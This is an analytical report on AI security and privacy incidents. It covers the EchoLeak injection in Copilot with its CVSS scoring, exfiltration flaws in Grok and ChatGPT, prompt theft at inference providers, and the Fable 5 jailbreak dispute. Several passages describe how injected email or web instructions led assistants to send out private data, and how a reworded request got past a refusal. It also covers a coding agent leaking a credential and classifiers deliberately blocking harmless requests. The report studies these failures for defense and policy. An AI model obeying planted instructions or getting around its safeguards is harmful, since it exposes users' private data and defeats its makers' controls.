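Extraction matters in American courts because of fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues note that two 2025 judgments found that training a model can be fair use, and that the plaintiffs in both cases had not shown that the model reproduced their books to any substantial extent. In the Times case, Judge Sidney Stein let key claims proceed in April 2025, relying partly on the newspaper's many examples of copied output, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against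 OpenAI Alive* (2025). Rijo reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in early November 2026.

### The Munich ruling

In a similar case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in large part in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich largely upheld GEMA's claims but dismissed one about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the songwriters, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

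The court found that the output on the user's screen was a copy, and so was the text memorized inside the model, whether or not anyone asks for it. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that German law allows copying for text and data mining, but that the court applied this exception only to preparing the training material, not to the training itself.

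OpenAI also lost on the question of responsibility. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held the company, not its users, liable for the outputs because simple prompts had been enough to produce them and the company had chosen the training data and built the models. This reasoning would apply less easily to a text that came out only after thousands of jailbreak attempts, which is why OpenAI's use of the word "hacked" could matter. The finding about copies inside the model doesn't depend on the prompt in the same way, because a jailbreak would only be a means of showing that the copy exists.

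OpenAI appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the higher court in Munich. In July 2026 the same regional court ruled in GEMA's favour again, in a case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared a model to an MP3 file, which stores a song even though the copy is imperfect. This contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI, so the legal status of memorized text depends on the country.

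### A phone number and a novel

A novelist whose book can be extracted from a model has an economic and legal complaint. The harm is real if many readers use the model instead of buying the book, but the extraction studies give little reason to expect that. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, write that there are "easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". The $120 cost of extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude supports this. Extracting it from Gemini cost less than many paperbacks, but nearly a quarter of the text was missing. A court can also repair much of the damage by awarding money, and a publisher can sell a licence.

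Money helps a private person less when a model reveals their home address or phone number. The person never offered the information for sale, probably does not know that the model has it, and cannot make a stranger forget it. OpenAI argues in its brief that nobody owns facts, which is a good defence against a newspaper when a model paraphrases the news. A phone number is also a fact, so copyright does not protect it, and a person who wants to keep it private has to rely on privacy law.

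Copyright protects published works, so the concern about books remains even if the extracted text was already public. Prior publication is a much stronger objection to the concern about personal data, especially for the 2023 extraction. Nasr and colleagues confirmed their matches by finding them in public web text, so every personal detail they verified was, or had been, available online. Their attack also produced whatever the model happened to emit and could not look up a chosen person, so a search engine would have been far more useful to a stalker in 2023. They thought that stronger attacks might be able to target individuals.

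But the study's method could confirm only public text. Any passages from private documents would have counted as unconfirmed, so the study can't rule out private documents in the training data.

The objection also assumes that public information stays public. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes the European right to have personal data erased, which has applied to search engines since 2014 and to other organisations that hold such data since 2018. With some conditions and exemptions, the right covers information that a person has already disclosed and no longer wants others to see. Someone can use it to have an old page with their phone number taken down, but a model trained on that page may still contain the number.

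Not everyone whose details are public chose to publish them. American regulators released the Enron emails after investigating the company, and the addresses that GPT-J reproduced include those of people who had only written to a colleague. Anyone can download GPT-J, so no company can withdraw it or put a filter in front of every copy. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering and anonymising the data before training.

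## The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw and theft from connected accounts

Companies connect language models to live mailboxes and shared folders, so a prompt hack can reach emails and files that were never on the public web. Cleaning the training data does not protect them, because the assistant reads them while it works. One of the best-documented flaws of this kind is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

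### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When a user asks it something, it finds relevant passages in the organisation's own material and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among the sources Copilot can use. A question about a client might add the contract, the invoices and a colleague's frank remarks to the prompt.

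Strangers can get text into the prompt too, because anyone can write to a company's email addresses. In EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection, instructions in a single email led Copilot to collect private data and send it to the attacker in a web request. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's filter for injected prompts and several other defences. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the recipient did not have to follow a link or open an attachment. The data left through the victim's own Copilot session, so the attacker presumably depended on the victim using Copilot, but ordinary use was enough.

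Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June, when it was listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft called it "AI command injection" in its advisory, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Customers did not have to install anything because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

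Microsoft also said that bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Because it runs the service, Microsoft is better placed than anyone to know, but it had a reason to reassure customers and could not rule out a theft that left no recognisable trace. The flaw stayed open for about four months after the report and for an unknown time before it.

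If someone had exploited EchoLeak, the victims would have included people who had never used Copilot, such as clients and job applicants whose letters were in the mailbox. The loss of privacy would have been permanent. An outsider normally needs a stolen password to read a company's internal files, so the flaw would have greatly expanded what an attacker could do. The potential harm was therefore far worse than in any of the chatbot pranks, although the known harm was smaller than DPD's, which lost the use of its chatbot.

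### How EchoLeak scored 9.3

Software companies usually rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3, which counts as critical. The rating comes from a short code called a vector, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) reproduces. Each of the vector's eight parts describes one aspect of the flaw, and CVSS version 3.1 converts these descriptions into numbers.

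| Part | Question | Answer for EchoLeak | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV:N | From where can someone attack? | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| AC:L | Does the attack need special conditions? | No | 0.77 |
| PR:N | Does the attacker need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| UI:N | Does anyone else have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| S:C | Does the damage extend beyond the flawed component? | Yes | Changes the formula |
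| C:H | How badly does confidentiality suffer? | Severely | 0.56 |
| I:L | Can the attacker alter data? | To a limited extent | 0.22 |
| A:N | Can the attacker put the system out of action? | No | 0 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the flaw is to exploit:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

The last three measure the damage. CVSS first combines them into a sub-score, ISS:

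ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.

When the damage extends beyond the flawed component, the impact is

7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15 = 4.717.

The second term only matters when the damage is close to total, and here it subtracts about 0.004. The last step adds the two results, multiplies by 1.08 (again because the damage extends beyond one component) and rounds up to one decimal place, with a ceiling of 10:

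1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which becomes 9.3.

The score is a little less precise than it looks, because the inputs to the formula are judgements. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw independently and gave it 7.5, which is only "high", as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. In both records, the attacker needs no account and no help from the victim. The formula gives 7.5 if the damage stays within one component and the attacker can read data but not alter it, which may be how the database reached its figure. The impact is then 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, the factor of 1.08 no longer applies, and the total is 7.48 before rounding. Microsoft's judgement that the damage spread beyond one component seems the better one, since a flaw in Copilot exposed files that people kept in other products. But two competent scorers could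 easily disagree about whether an assistant and the mailbox it reads are separate components.

Neither number depends on whose data was at risk or how many people were exposed. The flaw had the same published score for a hospital that holds medical records as for a florist, and a flaw in a product with ten users can score as high as one in a product with millions. CVSS lets an organisation adjust the score for its own circumstances, but the headlines quote the unadjusted score.

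The published score also does not reflect whether anyone used the flaw. An optional adjustment for the state of attack tools and the existence of a fix has only a small effect. For a flaw that researchers have demonstrated and the maker has officially fixed, the calculation is 9.3 × 0.94 × 0.95, which rounds up to 8.4, so EchoLeak would still rate as "high" after it had stopped working. That is reasonable for a score meant to show a security team how bad an attack could be, but it is misleading to read 9.3 as a measure of harm that people suffered.

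### Three conditions for theft

Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability. Willison (2025) was less impressed by its novelty and called it an "extended variant" of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Days later Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out what such attacks have in common. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that combines three things:

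1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered;
3. a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

Copilot could read the company's files, read strangers' emails and trigger a web request. An assistant that lacks one of these abilities is much safer against theft. For example, an attacker has nothing to steal from an assistant that browses the web but has no private data, and can't get confidential files out of one that has no way to send data.

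The conditions are easy to meet by accident. A mailbox meets the first two because it holds private messages and accepts mail from anyone. Something as inconspicuous as loading an image from a website or showing the user a link to click can meet the third. Willison's example of a single tool that meets all three is a connector for GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. It could read public comments that an attacker might have posted, open private code, and publish proposed changes that anyone could see.

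Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases, including ChatGPT in April 2023, Google Bard that November and Slack in August 2024. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data left by. This blocks a known route, but the model remains as likely as before to follow a stranger's instructions. In August 2026, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix, a new attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

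Filters that try to recognise malicious instructions are another possible defence. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past such a filter. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one email will probably block an identical copy, but an attacker can keep sending reworded emails at almost no cost.

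Willison advises users who connect their own tools to avoid combining the three capabilities. Developers can also design an assistant so that untrusted text it reads cannot trigger any action with consequences. Both remedies are sound, but they remove much of what people want from an assistant. One that handles correspondence needs all three capabilities, because it has to read mail from strangers, access its user's private information and send replies. Companies will probably keep selling such assistants, leaving their customers to rely on partial defences.

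The three conditions predict whether theft is possible, but not how much harm it would do. An assistant connected to a bowling club's calendar meets them as fully as one connected to a law firm's archive. They also don't cover harms other than theft. The recruiter's software that approved the doctored CV harmed the honest applicant without needing to send any data out.

### Grok and ChatGPT

In August 2026 the security company Adversa showed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could be made to send a user's data to an attacker. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page that the attacker had prepared, encrypted instructions hidden in the page could trigger the leak. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) lists the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and current chat history as data that could leak. The chat history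 is the most worrying, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and marriages.

Adversa reported the flaw on 3 June 2026 to xAI and to HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders for such reports. It followed up in August and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. Adversa says there was no patch, CVE number or public advisory at that point. Microsoft handled EchoLeak better in that it eventually published an advisory and said whether it knew of any victims. The lack of a patch is a smaller difference than it looks, because Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and xAI had known about Grok's flaw for only eleven weeks.

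The attack worked in roughly 40 percent of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 65 percent. Even a 20 percent rate would be enough for a thief who can leave a page online and wait for many people to ask Grok about it. SC Media reports that the same technique got past safety rules in Google's Gemini, so the weakness is not limited to one company.

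The label "zero-click" fits EchoLeak better than the Grok attack, which The AI Downside also calls zero-click. A Grok user had to ask about the attacker's page, whereas an EchoLeak attacker could choose a victim and email them. CVSS scores would reflect this difference if the scorer counted the Grok user's request as user interaction. Changing only the user interaction value in EchoLeak's vector lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2.

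Adversa sells protection against attacks like this one, so it has an interest in finding alarming flaws. Its demonstration is still good evidence that the leak was possible, though it isn't evidence that a criminal ever used the attack. Without a statement from xAI, outsiders have little basis for judging whether anyone did.

ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks and that users could connect to a Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that an email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's web address. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025. It was fixed in early August and acknowledged as resolved in September. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

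That last point is less reassuring because ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's servers, not from the victim's computer, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have shown nothing unusual. A company can normally search its own records for signs of a theft, but if the assistant runs in the cloud, it may have to ask the supplier, whose statement is the best evidence available but also the hardest to check.

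The second ChatGPT flaw came to light in September 2026. Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*, reported that attackers could take over another person's session, with data leaking across accounts. This does not establish that anyone's session was hijacked. A hijacked session would presumably expose whatever its owner could see there, and possibly any accounts the owner had connected, so the harm could range from trivial to disastrous. The flaw's severity is hard to judge without OpenAI's own account of what a session exposed.

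### Theft without prompt hacking

Private data can also leak from an AI product when nobody has tricked the model. Whatever an assistant reads for its user goes into a prompt, which often travels through several companies' computers. Many products rent their models from inference providers, companies that run models on their own servers. Some reach those providers through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers.

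The security company Dragos tested how well these suppliers keep prompts private. According to Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, the company planted bait in about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The bait consisted of unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have obtained it from that prompt. Thieves took only a small fraction of the planted prompts.

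Dragos found that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attackers in the largest theft took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. They tested some keys within hours, then searched the accounts for more secrets.

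Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which rules out prompt hacking for those requests. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic at the point where it first reached the provider. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* notes that this is an interpretation of the pattern, not a confirmed cause, but if it is right, a customer's privacy settings could not have protected the data. In the other two breaches, the thieves took some requests that Dragos had marked for "zero data retention", which means the provider should not store the prompt.

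The providers handled real customers' requests alongside the bait, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too. This is stronger evidence of victims than exists for EchoLeak, ShadowLeak or the Grok flaw. The method also tends to undercount theft, because it detects thieves only when they use what they stole, such as a password, and not when they just read a stolen letter.

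Other leaks in the study did not require a break-in. Some sellers on an online marketplace for AI services offered the lowest prices and logged the prompts they received. One of them, apparently using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Dragos also found that one gateway had been sending part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The gateway's operator says it has stopped.

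Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI laboratory, which it did not name, had visited the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. Dragos took this as proof that the whole prompt had been kept. But a system could store links and discard the rest, so the evidence proves only that part of the prompt was kept for more than three weeks. The staff may also have been looking into Dragos's own complaint.

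The Chinese company MiniMax has explained similar behaviour in its own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises its notice of 24 November, in which MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, including some marked for zero data retention, then stored the links and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the stored links and said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the links. Checking links for danger is a plausible purpose, but the system still broke the promise of zero data retention made to customers.

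Dragos sells security services, as Adversa does, but other companies' actions support its findings. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the gateway removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the individual connections through which providers offer particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautions. OpenRouter notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings did not show a breach of its own systems. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three providers, and they may not be the same three.

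In *Security event*, the supplier Together AI tells customers about an incident involving some of the prompts they submitted in June and July 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, an AI agent helping to write the company's software put a login credential in a public code repository. An intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts, five of which contained researchers' bait. No attacker had to mislead the agent, which made the sort of mistake human programmers also make.

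Ordinary software flaws can also expose private data. NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder exploited a flaw in the program that ran its models and downloaded account details, such as names and email addresses, for about 100 users. The intruder also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents, and could have watched some users' requests as the server processed them. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened users' stored conversations or their uploaded files in its private chat service.

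Willison's conditions give no protection against thefts like these. An assistant that never reads a stranger's text can still lose its user's letters if an intruder gets into the company running the model. Someone choosing an assistant for confidential work therefore has to ask both what a hostile email could make it do and which companies receive the prompts. Dragos advises choosing the providers directly, avoiding marketplaces of resellers and checking that a privacy setting changes where the requests go.

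## The filter bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline

An attacker using EchoLeak would have gone after other people's data, whereas someone who gets past a content filter usually wants an answer, a piece of code or something else that the model's maker meant to withhold. The harm depends on what that person could already have done without the model's help. This became a political dispute in June 2026, when the US government restricted two AI models in response to a reported jailbreak and their maker took both offline worldwide.

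The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, because the underlying model is unusually good at hacking. According to Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, Mythos was the first model to complete both practice ranges that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test hacking ability.

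### From release to recall and back

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 within days of its release. Its researchers found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

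A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever they lived. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

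Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Talks in Washington reached an impasse the following Tuesday but later resumed. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

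### What Amazon's researchers found

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes Moussouris as saying that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

She says that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they reworded the request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that Moussouris describes as tests of the repairs. But Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

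A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for a way into a program. Moussouris argues that defenders need this kind of help finding and repairing flaws. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

Anthropic's main defence is that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-level models.

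This is good evidence that those flaws did not require Fable 5, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass. If weak models can find every flaw in a test, the test cannot show what a stronger model would do with harder ones. The same rewording might also have led Fable 5 to find unknown flaws in an important program, and Anthropic's comparison would not have revealed this. A better test would apply the bypass to code containing flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models cannot. Anthropic says it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, but it does not describe such a test in its account.

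### The government's case

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. A source close to Anthropic disputed that Amodei had refused, telling Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never declined to fix a problem.

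Accounts also differ on how much the bypass unlocked. Axios's sources said it gave access to "portions" of the Mythos model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. If so, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would be badly misleading. But there is no public evidence that the bypass unlocked those full abilities, and Moussouris described nothing like that in Amazon's report.

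The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order, so the severity of the order is a poor guide to how serious the jailbreak was. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, although Anthropic says officials did not raise this when discussing the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. By then Anthropic had told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that were to get Mythos.

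Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That description, which comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI, is hard to reconcile with an order to withdraw the model, though strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

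An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy had also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

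The legal basis for the order is also in dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the letter's legal ground "very shaky". He told Herrera and Nolan that these powers were never meant for publicly accessible AI systems, whose users send questions to a model without receiving a copy of it.

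### What outside experts added

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed. Kahn reports that they considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. They also said that several other models could do reviews like the one in Amazon's test. If Moussouris was the only outside expert to have read the report, the other signatories were giving an informed opinion about AI models in general, not checking Amazon's finding. Their view does not fit easily with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model.

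British testers had been developing a jailbreak that seems more worrying than Amazon's bypass. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (a group that attacks systems to test them), announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), his team needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked on tasks in which the model used tools over several steps.

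Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with Davies's account, which claimed only progress towards one. But Anthropic also said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign responses or minor findings. That is harder to reconcile with the malicious answers and multi-step tasks in AISI's results, unless AISI had not yet disclosed them or Anthropic judged them minor. It is unclear whether AISI's work influenced the American order.

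Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan suggest that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. That is probably unattainable. According to the UK government, AISI's testers had found a way past every system they had examined. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The difficulty of finding the remaining gaps and the danger they pose matter more to a decision about withdrawing a model, but the proof does not measure either. Fable 5 seemed harder to jailbreak than earlier models. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) counted 11 already known jailbreaks that worked on it, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8.

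### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately built Fable 5 to block some harmless requests. The reason is that security work is often dual use, meaning that the same skill serves attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. Professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 is meant to block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
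- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and repairing simple flaws.

A safety classifier cannot sort requests perfectly. If it blocked only requests that looked dangerous, it would miss harmful ones that looked slightly safer than they were. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier to also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

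Because of the margin, some successful jailbreaks do little harm. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier but yields only material within the margin, or occasionally something ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes as a reusable recipe for harmful processes that need many exchanges with the model. A break-in usually takes many steps, so such a recipe is much more useful to an attacker than a single harmful answer.

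On 30 June Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. Most of Amazon's finding fits that description, since Anthropic lists repairing simple flaws as benign and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and makes no exception for exploits that other models can develop. Anthropic may be right that the demonstration was harmless, but its argument depends on the comparison with other models rather than on its own categories.

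### What the safeguards and the shutdown cost

When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported at launch that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. Security professionals were probably switched to Opus 4.8 more often than other users, because their ordinary work resembles what the classifiers look for. Resilient Cyber reported that the classifier switched its writer to Opus 4.8 during a search for recent research on jailbreaks. Stamos's letter recalled that the safeguards were so aggressive that people in the security field joked about them on launch day.

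In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the benefit. The benefit also looks small if, as Anthropic maintains, the technique produced only routine defensive work. Moussouris had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did find a way to block the technique, but its admission that the classifier flags more harmless requests supports her prediction about defenders.

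Some customers also lost privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it acknowledges that this is a real drawback. The thefts from inference providers show why a customer might prefer that nobody store their prompts.

The shutdown left the public without Fable 5 for about eighteen days. According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies lost access overnight. In Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that the controls restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems. But Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. If those models and competitors' models can do the same routine security work as Fable 5, as critics say when they argue that the jailbreak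 was minor, then losing Fable 5 cannot have hurt that work very much. This reasoning applies less to organisations that lost Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and can do more.

None of these accounts identifies anyone harmed by an attacker using Amazon's bypass. The known harm came from the response to it. That response may still have been right, since officials were trying to prevent an attack, but the case for the order depends on how dangerous the bypass could have become.

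### How the draft severity scale works

After the shutdown, Anthropic argued that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out a similar gap in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the lack of a standard benchmark for jailbreak severity.

Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

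| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
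| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, or "informational", however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of four levels, which are low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4).

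That result is provisional. An assessor who thinks it understates the danger can raise it, but nobody can lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; it can't be blocked quickly; or it becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the one below, but it does not define "several". A CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 if each step tripled the severity, and 125 times as serious if each step multiplied it by five. Averaging the levels of a company's jailbreaks would therefore be misleading, because one critical case can outweigh dozens of low ones.

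Adding the scores makes more sense on an exponential scale than it may seem to. Suppose that the danger of a jailbreak is roughly

danger = gain × breadth × ease × availability.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(danger) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability).

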